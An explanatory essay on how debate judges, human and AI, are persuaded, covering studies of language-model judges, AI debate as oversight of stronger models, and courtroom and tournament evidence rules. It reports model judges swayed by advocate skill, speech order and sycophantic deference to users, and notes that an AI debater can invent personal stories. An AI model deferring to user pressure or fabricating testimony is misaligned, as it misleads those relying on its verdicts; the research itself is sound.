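A judge who has to choose between two sides can't accept both, so a general readiness to accept arguments should do less harm in a debate. The judge may instead favour whichever side has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis measured this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), using 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides.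 Each of the 20 model judges read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and then decided the case. Some of the judges were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

Because competent judges had disagreed, no verdict was plainly wrong, so Suttle and Lillis instead measured how far the better advocate's win rate was from 50%. If the advocates argue each side equally often, this equals the shift in the fixed-evidence test, so a shift of 8 points means the better advocate wins 58% of the time.

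Averaged over all pairs of advocates, win rates differed from 50% by 8 to 20 points, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, the difference ranged from 13 to 41 points, so with one judge the stronger advocate won 91% of the time. Part of the average difference is noise, because the measure counts any departure from 50%, whichever advocate benefits. With about 100 trials for each pair, chance alone would produce an average of about 4 points.

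These figures aren't directly comparable with the 8.6 points for people judging the detective debates. The facts in those debates stayed nearly the same, whereas a better legal advocate may have found a better legal argument, and a good judge should respond to that.

Suttle and Lillis therefore tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form. They gave the advocates either the facts alone or the facts with a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made. If the weaker advocates were losing because they missed good legal points, the summary should have helped them catch up. The judges' average shift was smaller with the summary in 14 of 20 set-ups, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

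A more direct test pitted an advocate with the summary against the same advocate without it. Four judges assessed each of two advocates, and the version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons. Depending on the judge, GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, won 56% to 68% of the time with the summary, and GPT-5.1 won 51% to 59%. Legal content therefore seems to help, and to help more when the advocate would otherwise miss it. But the gains were small, and the eight results are not fully independent because the judges read arguments from the same collection. Suttle and Lillis did not change an argument's style while keeping its legal points the same, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining advantage came from rhetoric.

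They also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The models may be responding to something that people don't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than if they had guessed, so their judgments aren't a firm standard.

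The judges also differed in how they responded to the number of arguments, which made a significant difference to who won for eight of them. Five of the eight, including all four versions of Qwen, an open model, favoured the advocate who made more arguments. The other three, two versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1, favoured the one who made fewer.

### When the order of the speeches changes the verdict

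Suttle and Lillis then showed the judges some of the same cases with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. Between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Three judges consistently favored the party that came first, and five favored the party that came second.

A judge can be unstable without having such a preference. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 nano chose the first party 51% of the time, but reversing the order of the parties changed its verdict in 58% of cases, slightly more than the 50% expected if it had tossed a coin each time.

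Not every change is due to the order, because a model can give different verdicts on identical text. With no arguments to read, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time on average. Two separate runs of such a judge could disagree in as many as

2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15%

of cases. Its verdict changed in only 11% of cases when the order was reversed, so order may have had no effect on it at all. For GPT-5 nano the same calculation gives at most 40%, well below the 58% observed. To measure the effect of order properly, a researcher should run each order several times.

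A third experiment helps to explain why some weak models seemed so hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide a case without any arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite verdict. The table compares four of the judges:

| Judge | Average shift toward the better advocate | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
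|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning | 11 points | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 11 points | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | 19 points | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 9 points | 58% | 82% |

The shifts are for advocates who had only the facts, and the Gemini row uses version 3 for the first column and version 3.1 for the others. GPT-5 nano has the smallest shift of the four judges, but the other columns suggest this is because it agrees with almost any argument and can't tell which of two is stronger, so neither advocate gains much. DeepSeek seems better able to tell a strong argument from a weak one, which gives the better advocate a larger advantage. A small shift is therefore a good sign only if the judge also keeps its verdict when the order changes and responds to a change in the evidence.

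Four versions of Claude gave up their first answer in 11% to 44% of cases when they saw only the opposing argument, but in 55% to 88% when the argument came as a user's reply to that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A debate judge has no single user to please, because the two sides want opposite verdicts.

### When an opponent helps a weak model judge

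In AI debate, the judge will often be weaker than the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this setup in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. A strong model proposed an answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In consultancy, the strong model defended its answer. In debate, a second copy of the strong model decided for itself whether the answer was right and told the judge why.

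They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with what share of the answers that deserve the verdict receive it. If half the answers are wrong, a judge that accepts every answer is right half the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.33, the average of 0.67 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". Macro-F1 therefore penalises judges for accepting answers readily, the tendency Cai and colleagues found.

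The table shows how much debate improved this score. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the arguments for themselves instead of only summarising them:

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
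| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had little advantage over the judge, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken, perhaps because they treated the critic's opinion as a substitute for checking. This might also help explain the mixed results from model judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though nobody measured whether those judges checked anything.

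One programming problem shows how the process works. The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram that starts from one point) whose branch sizes add up to a required total. The proposed program rejected a total only if it was smaller than *n*, the number of points. But the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point is attached directly to the first. The first point then heads a branch of size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 points is a branch of size 1.

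Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a test case with three points and a required total of 3. The judge worked out that the total must be at least 5, saw that the program would accept 3, and rejected it. The critic had reduced the dispute to one small claim, which the judge could check without solving the whole problem.

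In a failed debate, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and then dismissed the objection with high confidence. Readers can therefore mistake a detailed list of checks for real verification.

Debate seems to have made the judges better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not merely stricter. In the three successful pairings, they accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones. An instruction encouraging scepticism made judges reject many more correct answers and brought little benefit, much as the conservative instruction had with images. Later rebuttals added nothing measurable in the successful pairings. Between 94% and 99% of the time, judges who read only the critic's first message reached the same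 verdict as those who read the full debate.

The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also shrank when Elasky and colleagues used a simpler prompt, though it remained significant. These problems suit a critic unusually well, because one failed input proves a program wrong. No comparable test could disprove the insurer's claim that the owner sent his staff home to empty the building. A critic could say that he sent them home because the evening was quiet, but the judge would still have to decide which explanation was more likely.

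## Rules on what debaters may present

Suppose a restaurant owner's lawyer, in a case about how a fire began, wants to show the jury a photograph of a child's high chair melted to the floor. The photograph is genuine, but the chair would have melted whatever the cause. One solution is to exclude the photograph rather than rely on jurors to resist its influence. Milder rules let debaters use their material but require them to show where it came from, or limit how long they can speak before their opponent responds.

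### Excluding relevant evidence

US federal courts can exclude the photograph under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The December 2024 text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets a court exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers, including unfair prejudice, misleading the jury and wasting time, substantially outweigh its value as proof. Because the danger must substantially outweigh the value, the jury sees the photograph if the two are about equal.

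Evidence can hurt one side without being unfairly prejudicial. The unpaid rent hurts the owner because it makes arson more probable, which is what evidence is supposed to do. Prejudice is unfair when it draws jurors toward a decision on an improper basis, such as pity for a family that might have been sitting at the table. But if the wall behind the chair has burn marks that show where the fire started, the photograph helps answer the disputed question, and the court has to ask whether a picture of the wall alone would do as well.

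That way of weighing evidence comes from the Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief in 1993 after a fight in which someone fired at least one shot. Prosecutors charged him with assault, using a gun in a violent crime, and possessing a gun after a serious criminal conviction. For the last charge, they had to prove that he had such a conviction.

Old Chief's earlier conviction was for an assault that caused serious injury. He offered to admit that he had a conviction of the kind the law required, as long as the jury didn't learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, and the trial court backed the prosecutor. The jurors saw a record that named the crime and the victim, and they found Old Chief guilty on every count. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four.

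Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, agreed with the prosecutor on the general principle that a defendant usually can't force the prosecution to replace its evidence with an admission. "A syllogism is not a story," he wrote. One account of a shooting may show who fired, how the victim died and what the gunman intended, while an admission covers only the point it mentions. Jurors may also need to know what a defendant did before they can accept the responsibility of sending him to prison. If the charge involves a gun and nobody produces one, jurors who expected to see it may hold that against the prosecutor. If a bare announcement replaces part of the story, they may wonder what the court is hiding.

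He nevertheless ruled for Old Chief, because a court should compare each piece of evidence with the available substitutes. If a substitute proves as much with less risk of prejudice, the original is worth less than it would be alone. Otherwise a lawyer could offer the most inflammatory version first, knowing he could fall back on the milder one. Old Chief's admission proved everything the law required about his past. The record added the name of the crime, which could lead jurors to think that a man who had committed one assault had probably committed another, or that he belonged in prison anyway.

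The two arguments are compatible because the conviction came from a court judgment unrelated to the fight, so leaving out the name of the offense left no gap in the account of what Old Chief did that day. If he had instead offered to admit part of what happened in the fight, the prosecutor could normally have refused and called witnesses.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in dissent, didn't see how direct proof of part of the charge could be unfair. She argued that people are convicted of particular, named crimes, and she thought jurors would be as puzzled by a gap in the story about a conviction as by any other gap. Since the prosecution has to prove every part of the charge beyond reasonable doubt, she argued, it should be able to choose its proof.

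O'Connor is right that the majority relied on a guess about what puzzles jurors. Lempert (2001) discusses the opinion's picture of the jury and the research it calls for. The majority still has the better argument on this point, because the prosecutor lost nothing he was entitled to use. The jury would still have learned that the law barred Old Chief from having a gun.

Souter's defence of storytelling is harder to assess. He valued narrative partly because it keeps jurors willing to draw the inferences an honest verdict needs. The experiment on the Johnson murder case supports this psychological claim, but in that experiment, putting the same facts in story order changed verdicts. A story can make people willing to draw unjustified inferences as well as justified ones, and Rule 403 does little about a misleading story built entirely from unobjectionable facts.

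Someone also has to decide what to exclude. In a jury trial, the court judge can look at a photograph and keep it from the jurors. A tournament adjudicator hears a story before he can object to it, and then has to try to disregard it. Organisers of an AI debate could have a separate person or program screen the speeches, but the screener may remove something the honest side needs without the judge ever knowing.

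Since December 2024, federal courts have had a more lenient rule for diagrams, animations and other illustrative aids. Under Rule 107, a lawyer may use an aid to help jurors understand the evidence unless its dangers substantially outweigh its usefulness. The aid isn't evidence, and jurors normally can't take it into their deliberations. If the insurer's lawyer shows an animation of a man pouring petrol across the kitchen, the jurors will remember it but normally can't replay it while they argue about whether anyone bought petrol.

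### Making speakers show their sources

Tournaments rarely ban a topic or an image in advance. American policy debaters, who argue over government policy using published research, instead have to show that their evidence exists. At the college level, the National Debate Tournament (2026) requires a citation complete enough for others to find the original, including the publication, date, page and, if the original names one, the author. Speakers must say aloud when they are paraphrasing, and the written copy must show which words they read.

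Debaters must hand over the evidence they present when judges or opponents ask for it. A judge who finds that a team distorted or falsified evidence gives the team a loss and the speaker responsible zero points. If at least two judges on a panel agree, the case goes to the tournament director, and the team can lose its place in the knockout rounds.

School rules are similar. The National Speech & Debate Association, the largest such body for American schools, counts evidence as non-existent if the debater can't produce the source or the source doesn't contain the words. Its *Debate Evidence Rules* (2015) also count a paraphrase as non-existent if there is no original to check it against. The association also bans "clipping", or claiming to have read a whole passage after skipping parts of it. It has issued newer manuals, so some wording may have changed.

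According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Debate Evidence Guide*, when a debater formally protests an opponent's evidence, the judge stops the round and examines it. The opponent loses the debate if the protest is justified; otherwise, the debater who made the protest loses.

This rule discourages reckless accusations, but less so when a debater expects to lose. A debater who thinks she has a 70% chance of winning anyway should protest only if she is more than 70% sure the judge will agree with her. One who thinks she has a 10% chance gains from a protest that is only 15% likely to succeed. The rule can therefore keep a debater who is ahead from raising a reasonable suspicion, while still tempting one who is behind to gamble. Letting debaters ask for a source without making a formal accusation avoids some of these problems.

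The case for sourcing rules is that listeners are poor at spotting invented facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. A source lets the opponent check a claim instead of relying on instinct. However, it is hard to measure how well the rules prevent fabrication, because successful fabrications go unreported.

In parliamentary debating, the format of the world university championships, speakers rely on general knowledge instead of sources. Judges accept a plausible claim if nobody rebuts it, so they could accept an invented example, such as a café that burned down because of its wiring.

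This has advantages too. A speaker who can't read out an expert's conclusion has to explain why her claim is likely, and a small university doesn't need a research team to compete. In policy debate, a well-staffed team can arrive with better evidence files. Many citations can also impress a judge who never asks whether the cited claims are true, even though a citation proves only that somebody published the claim.

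Parliamentary judges could borrow part of the policy approach without demanding page numbers. When an exact figure matters to the result, an opponent could ask where the speaker learned it. People can check an answer such as "from last year's fire-service report" after the debate. A speaker who has no answer should get credit only for the reasoning around the figure.

### Why a true quotation can still mislead

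In AI debates, software can check some sources instantly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters quoted from science-fiction stories that were hidden from the judges, and a program compared each quotation with the story. It marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations.

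The judges' success in these debates doesn't measure how much the checking helped. Consultants had the same tool, so debate's advantage over consultancy must have come from something else.

The program can catch invented quotations, but it doesn't check what real ones prove. If a character in a story lies about never having opened the airlock, a quotation of his denial will still pass. The program also doesn't check what a debater says in her own words. She can quote a harmless line accurately and then misdescribe what it means, and the judge may trust her description more because the quotation is real.

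Debaters can just as easily leave words out. Suppose the electrician's note in the restaurant case reads: "Scorched junction box in kitchen. Serious fire risk if left. Replaced today." If the owner's lawyer quotes only the first two sentences, the quotation is exact but gives the judge the false impression that the fire risk remained.

Federal courts address this with Rule 106. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other can insist that the court immediately hear any other part that in fairness belongs with it. The insurer's lawyer wouldn't have to wait for his own turn, by which time the jurors might have built a story around the scorched box. An AI debate could similarly show the judge the sentences before and after each quotation. That would expose the trick with the note, but it wouldn't reveal a passage ten pages later that changed the meaning. To see that passage, the judge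 needs an opponent who has read the whole text and has enough of the word limit left to quote it.

The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Event Rules Manual* (2022) defines a "straw argument" as a position that an author describes in order to refute or characterise it, and prohibits debaters from claiming that the author holds that position. Suppose an economist writes, "Some say rent control always helps tenants," and spends the next page explaining why they are wrong. If a debater quoted that sentence as the economist's own view, a program that compares words would verify the quotation, and someone would have to read the page to find the mistake.

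### Length, order and reply

Rules about format don't require anyone to decide what is true, which makes them easier to apply. Each deals with only part of the problem:

| Rule | What it limits | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Word or time limit | Long lists of claims and padding | A metaphor or a short anecdote |
| Simultaneous speeches | The advantage of answering last | Style, on either side |
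| Judging in both orders | A preference for whoever comes first or last | Anything in the wording |
| Rebuttal | Claims the opponent can show to be wrong | Claims nobody can check |
| Cross-examination | Jargon, vagueness and unsupported certainty | A calm manner under questioning |

Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 150 words per argument over three rounds, and a consultant to 300, so the judge read up to 900 words either way. They wanted to keep the amount of information equal and to stop model judges from favouring longer answers. Carro and colleagues kept their debaters' turns short to hold human judges' attention.

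A limit should help with speakers who win by presenting many facts, like the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But refuting a claim takes longer than making one, even when both sides have the same limit. The debater described earlier made 21 claims, and her opponent could refute only ten. If both speeches were half as long, she would make ten claims and her opponent would refute five. Half would still go unanswered, though the judge would have fewer to keep track of.

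Short speeches also hurt a debater whose honest answer is complicated. Limiting the number of claims might work better than limiting words, because she could explain each one at length. But the judge would have to decide what counts as one claim, and debaters would soon learn to pack several into a sentence.

The debater who speaks second in each round can answer more of the opponent's arguments. If debater A always goes first in a three-round debate and B can read A's new argument before replying, B can answer all three of A's arguments, while A can answer only B's first two. If they write simultaneously and see only the earlier rounds, each can answer two.

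*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, with four language models as debaters and a fifth as judge. When debaters took turns, whoever went second had a significant advantage. The experiment used only one judge, and it can't show whether that judge became less accurate, because the questions had no agreed answers. Still, if a debater gains votes by speaking second, those votes aren't evidence that her argument is better.

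When debaters give simultaneous speeches, nobody answers either side's last argument, so a debater could save a false claim for the final round. Organisers can forbid new claims in that round, but then somebody has to decide whether a claim is new or a fuller version of an old one.

Simultaneous speeches also let researchers test for order effects. Since neither speech in a round replies to the other, B's can be put before A's without changing a word. If the speakers took turns, swapping the order would make B seem to answer an argument the judge hadn't read yet. Khan and colleagues had model judges decide every debate in both orders. Suppose a judge chooses A's side 70% of the time when A's speech comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average of 60% removes the effect of position, and the 20-point gap shows how large that effect was.

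With human judges, half should see one version and half the other. Averaging across the versions doesn't remove the effect of style, because if the owner's lawyer calls the wiring a time bomb, the phrase appears in both.

Equal speaking time doesn't guarantee an equal chance to reply. At the National Debate Tournament, each side gets 30 minutes in total, but the negative side gives a nine-minute speech and a six-minute rebuttal with only a three-minute cross-examination between them. The affirmative side then has six minutes to answer up to fifteen minutes of argument. In return, the affirmative side speaks last, so both sides have some grounds to object to the format.

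Rebuttal didn't stop styling from swaying judges in the detective-story debates, but a critic who gave a specific test case could help a weak model judge with the programming problems. This suggests that a reply works best when it gives the judge something to check, rather than just calling a moving story manipulative.

Cross-examination lets the opponent choose the subject. She can ask the insurer's investigator whether a wiring fire would also have caused the pyrolysis he found, and he can't talk about something else instead. In one format that Khan and colleagues used, the judge could question either debater after each round, which helps when the opponent has missed a point that troubles the judge.

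Questioning can also mislead, as when a lawyer tests an eyewitness's memory of trivial details. A practised debater can sound convincing while avoiding the question. Judges are safer writing down the question and the answer and comparing them later, away from the debater's delivery.

### When the evidence is the speaker's own experience

A rule against stories would be simpler, but it would most disadvantage people whose main evidence is their own experience. American policy debaters have argued about the use of such evidence for more than twenty years. In the early 2000s, Ede Warner's team at the University of Louisville challenged the reliance on published experts and used personal experience and hip-hop alongside academic work. Many of his debaters were Black, and they argued that the usual style of debate excluded people like them. In 2013, Ryan Wash and Elijah Smith of Emporia State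 University won the National Debate Tournament with arguments that drew on their own lives and criticised debate itself, although the official topic was energy production.

Their supporters argue that sourcing rules aren't neutral. Debaters can cite experts only on problems that experts have studied, and researchers may have ignored some. If tenants who fear eviction don't complain to officials, for instance, there may be no good figures on landlords who punish complaints. A student whose family was evicted for complaining knows something that isn't in published sources. A rule that lets debaters quote a newspaper columnist's opinion of her situation but bars her own account of it would be hard to defend.

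Opponents of arguments from personal experience worry about fairness. A team that has spent months researching energy can't prepare for every life story, and may have no decent way to question one. If a debater describes an assault, her opponent may feel he must either concede the point or attack her. The judge may feel that voting against her means saying her suffering didn't matter.

Part of this dispute is about relevance more than stories. The National Debate Tournament calls topicality a "voting issue", meaning that a team can lose because its case falls outside the set topic. A story about growing up beside a coal plant could support a topical case for changing energy policy, while academic articles about racism in debate might not. A judge who thinks a case is off topic should give that as the objection, not the form of the evidence.

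Courts generally require witnesses to testify from their own experience, and then let the other side question them. A debate judge can likewise allow personal testimony and let the other side question it. If a student says her landlord evicted her family two weeks after they reported mould, she is a good source on the dates of the complaint and the eviction, but a weaker one on the landlord's motive. Her case alone can't show how often such evictions happen or whether a proposed law would prevent them.

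Her opponent can therefore accept everything she says about her family and still dispute the law. He might ask whether the landlord gave another reason, or produce evidence that a similar law made landlords stop renting to families. Under the tournament's conduct policy, people may not demean one another, but they may make reasoned arguments that are painful to hear.

This reply only partly resolves the difficulty. Witnesses in court testify under oath, and lawyers often have months to investigate. A debater has ten minutes of preparation time in the whole round and can't call the landlord to check the story. Telling opponents about the story in advance would help, as college teams already post outlines of their cases online. If the other side had no fair chance to test a detail, the judge can believe the speaker is sincere and still not decide the round on that detail alone.

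An AI debater that tells a story about its own eviction is making it up. It can still quote a real tenant, as long as the judge can find out who she is, what else she said and how the debater chose her.

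## Rules on how the judge reaches a decision

If a witness holds up the photograph of the melted high chair before the court excludes it, the court judge can only tell the jurors to disregard it. Tournament adjudicators are in the jurors' position in every debate, because they have to disregard material they have already heard.

Rules on how judges reach a decision are meant to control how they use material they have already taken in. Researchers have tested instructions to disregard evidence and, less often, directions that explain how to weigh it. Support for checklists, rubrics and written reasons comes mostly from argument rather than tests.

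### Telling jurors to disregard evidence

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not reliably remove the effect.

The instructions can still be useful. Suppose 40% of jurors side with the restaurant owner if they never see the photograph, 60% if the court admits it, and 50% if the court tells them to disregard it. The instruction has halved the photograph's effect on jurors but not eliminated it. Sklansky (2015) argues that such instructions probably work, although imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others. This is compatible with the meta-analysis.

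Instructions to disregard evidence can also do harm. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* cites a review by Joel Lieberman and Jamie Arndt, who concluded that most research shows jurors failing to follow these instructions and that a warning may draw attention to the evidence. Jurors may resent being told what they can't consider, or may not understand the wording. They may also have already built the evidence into their story of the case, so that removing it would leave a gap. *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* points out that objections can have a similar effect, because jurors may take an objection as a sign that the lawyer is worried about the testimony and so think it more important.

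How well people can disregard evidence also depends on the kind of evidence. *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (Pickel, Karam and Warner, 2009) reports two experiments in which mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral, but unusual evidence still pushed them toward conviction. This suggests that judges may struggle to set aside a vivid story when asked to, since good storytellers choose unusual details.

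In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski reported experiments in which professional judges, too, had difficulty disregarding a demand that one side had made in settlement talks and a conversation protected by legal privilege.

Judges did better at disregarding a statement the police had obtained improperly. According to the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 20.7% of the judges who knew about the suppressed statement convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, but there is no sign of a large one. Judges' training may therefore help with some exclusion rules, but not necessarily all of them.

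### Why a reason for the instruction may help

Steblay and colleagues also found that jurors may comply more when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. The reason the judge gives seems to matter. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post on jury instructions, quotes a 1997 study by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers in which jurors disregarded evidence the judge had excluded as unreliable, but not evidence excluded on a legal technicality.

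This makes sense if jurors are trying to reach the right answer. A juror who learns that a recording is inaudible has a reason to stop believing what he thought he heard. But if the police made the recording without a warrant, the words on it are just as informative, and a juror who ignores them may feel he is choosing to be wrong. An explanation can even backfire, as it did in experiments published in 1995, when college students listened to an enacted theft trial in which the judge explained the legal grounds for excluding an earlier conviction.

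Competitive debating has its own exclusion rules. At the world championships, the last speaker for the opposition may not add new arguments, and judges must also ignore anything a speaker says more than 15 seconds over time. The ban on new arguments exists because nobody can reply to the last speech, and an argument that no opponent has had a chance to attack is weaker evidence than it seems. An adjudicator who thinks the ban is a technicality may find a good late argument hard to forget. If Kassin and Sommers's result carries over to adjudicators, organisers should explain the reason for the ban. None of the experiments described here appears to have tested this.

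### Explaining how to weigh the evidence

When excluding evidence isn't possible or desirable, a court can instead explain to jurors what makes that kind of evidence strong or weak. English judges already warn juries about eyewitnesses, usually after the witnesses have testified. Helm (2021) argues in *Evaluating witness testimony* that a short warning gives jurors a conclusion without the background they need to believe it or to see when it applies. The warning may also come too late, because jurors have already fitted the testimony into a story.

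She therefore wrote a longer direction that described research on false memories and gave examples, such as a witness identifying an innocent person because his face is familiar from somewhere else. She tested it on 411 British adults, who read a short murder case based loosely on that of Sam Hallam, whose conviction the Court of Appeal quashed in 2012. Before reading the evidence, some received the long direction, some a basic warning and some no direction.

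Helm also varied how good the evidence was. In the strong case, two witnesses linked the defendant to the killing straight away and independently. In the weak case, one witness named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from her. Eight memory experts read the weak case, and all of them would have acquitted. These are the percentages of mock jurors who convicted:

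| | No direction | Long direction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak eyewitness evidence | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| Strong eyewitness evidence | 72.1% | 73.3% |

A good direction should produce this pattern. If the direction had only made people suspicious of eyewitnesses, convictions should have fallen in both cases. Helm cites American research in which an instruction about eyewitnesses had that effect. Similarly, a warning to be conservative made model judges reject correct answers along with wrong ones.

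However, the two changes differ by 19 percentage points with a margin of error of about 21, so chance could explain why the direction seemed to help jurors tell weak evidence from strong. The basic warning did not significantly change verdicts, although it slightly lowered jurors' estimates of the defendant's responsibility. The jurors also read a summary and decided alone. Every direction came before the evidence, so the experiment can't show whether early timing helped.

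The effect on knowledge is clearer. Without a direction, 48.6% of participants agreed that witnesses sometimes identify someone they have seen in another context, compared with 70.9% of those given the long direction. A debate organiser could copy the method by using a worked example, before the first speech, to show judges how a true anecdote can mislead them about how often something happens. Just telling judges to beware of stories is less likely to help, and might also make them dismiss testimony that deserves weight.

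### Rating the evidence piece by piece

Item-by-item judgement, in which the judge rates each piece of evidence as it arrives, can also reduce the influence of a story. When Qiao and Lagnado's participants judged this way, their conclusions were closer to what their own ratings implied, but whichever side spoke last gained an advantage. The method can fail when one piece of evidence changes the meaning of another.

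Suppose the insurer produces a receipt showing that the restaurant owner bought petrol on the day of the fire. The judge decides that it favours arson by 4 to 1. He then sees a photograph of a petrol generator at the owner's market stall. On its own this says nothing about the fire, so he rates it 1 to 1. Multiplying the ratings still gives

4 × 1 = 4 to 1 in favour of arson.

But if the owner buys petrol for the generator every week, the receipt is about as likely in an accidental fire as in a deliberate one. Together, the two pieces of evidence have a likelihood ratio close to 1 to 1.

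A judge can avoid this by rating each piece of evidence as he hears it and reviewing the ratings once he has heard everything. He keeps the original ratings and writes a reason beside each one he changes. "The generator explains the petrol" is a good reason. If he has raised every rating for the side he now prefers and can't say why, his preference has probably changed the ratings, as it did for Holyoak and Simon's students. This procedure follows from the research but has not been tested.

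### Checklists and written reasons

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich recommended in 2007 that trial judges use checklists and written opinions more often, to slow down decisions they would otherwise make by intuition. Liu and colleagues mention checklists, explicit criteria and training among the proposed remedies for bias, but didn't test any of them on the judges in their study.

A checklist should help most with questions a judge would otherwise forget, such as "How did the speaker find this case?" during a moving story. But it can also encourage the judge to count the points each side wins without weighing them. If the insurer wins on motive, timing and opportunity, and the owner wins on where the fire started, the insurer leads three to one. Yet if the fire began inside a sealed junction box, that alone would decide the case for the owner. A checklist should therefore include the question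 of which answers could change the verdict.

It also needs specific questions. Any judge can answer yes to "Did you consider the evidence carefully?", but "What would you expect to see if the other side were right?" is harder to answer without having considered the evidence.

Written reasons let other people inspect a decision, and judges who have to write them may notice that they have none. But judges may also choose a winner first and then write a respectable defence. A judge moved by an emotional detail like the high chair would probably write about physical evidence like the scorched junction box. DebateUP's *Liga universitaria* (2025), a Spanish-language manual based on a later edition of the world championship rules, lists deciding first and justifying afterwards among judges' common mistakes, along with judging form instead of content.

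A judge's reasons reveal more if he states the fact that mattered most and says what he would have decided without it. If he would have reached the same verdict with none of the facts he lists, he hasn't given his real reason. Writing a provisional decision before discussing the case with anyone also makes it harder to adjust the reasons later.

### What tournaments tell their judges

Debating organisations give judges detailed standards, which are meant more to make results consistent and fair than to find the truth. Under the older WUDC manual, an argument's persuasiveness depends on how many plausible reasons there are for thinking it true and important, and on how clearly and powerfully the speaker explains them. Judges should give no credit for a well-spoken sentence that offers no reason for the conclusion, or for a reason that nobody can understand.

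Judges shouldn't reward a speaker for being funny or sounding intelligent, and they should consider a strong accent only if they can't understand the speaker. They also may not excuse bad reasoning by saying that the ordinary voter "would have fallen for it". This last rule is useful because without it a judge could recognize that an emotional appeal is poorly reasoned and still vote for it because it would persuade other people.

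Emphasizing the number of reasons is riskier. WUDC adds that the number of separate arguments doesn't matter, so a speaker shouldn't gain by raising ten topics, but she can still pile up plausible reasons for a single conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people respond to the number of claims even when many are false.

Judges' use of their own knowledge is the hardest part of judging to regulate. WUDC lets judges use what a regular newspaper reader would know, such as that Russia is a major oil producer, but not details of Iraqi troop movements. A judge who is an economist should treat "Laffer curve" as unexplained jargon unless the speaker says what it means. These limits keep one judge's expertise from deciding the debate. In an AI debate, however, a judge who knows that a claim is false should use that knowledge.

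Standards for style vary. WSDC gives 40% of the marks for content, 40% for style and 20% for strategy. Imagine these scores:

| | Content (40) | Style (40) | Strategy (20) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Speaker A | 30 | 27 | 14 | 71 |
| Speaker B | 28 | 30 | 14 | 72 |

Speaker B gets the higher mark although A has better content. That is reasonable if the aim is to teach public speaking, but the total doesn't measure who had better evidence. The Reagan Foundation's *Official Judge Handbook* (2026) goes further and has judges observe "story integration". *Instructions to judges*, from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, covers a moot court, where law students argue an invented case. It requires scores to reflect legal analysis and advocacy, not the merits of the case, because teams can't choose their side.

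Rubrics may also miss poor reasoning. Liu and colleagues adapted a rubric from Public Forum, an American school debate format, and had a language model use it to screen their detective debates. Both sides had to meet the standard before a debate could enter the experiment, but some of those debates contained fallacies the researchers had deliberately inserted. A competent-looking speech can therefore meet a rubric's standard even if its argument doesn't work. To score evidence properly, a rubric would need separate marks for whether a source exists, whether the speaker describes it accurately and whether it supports the conclusion.

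### Notes, and whether judges agree

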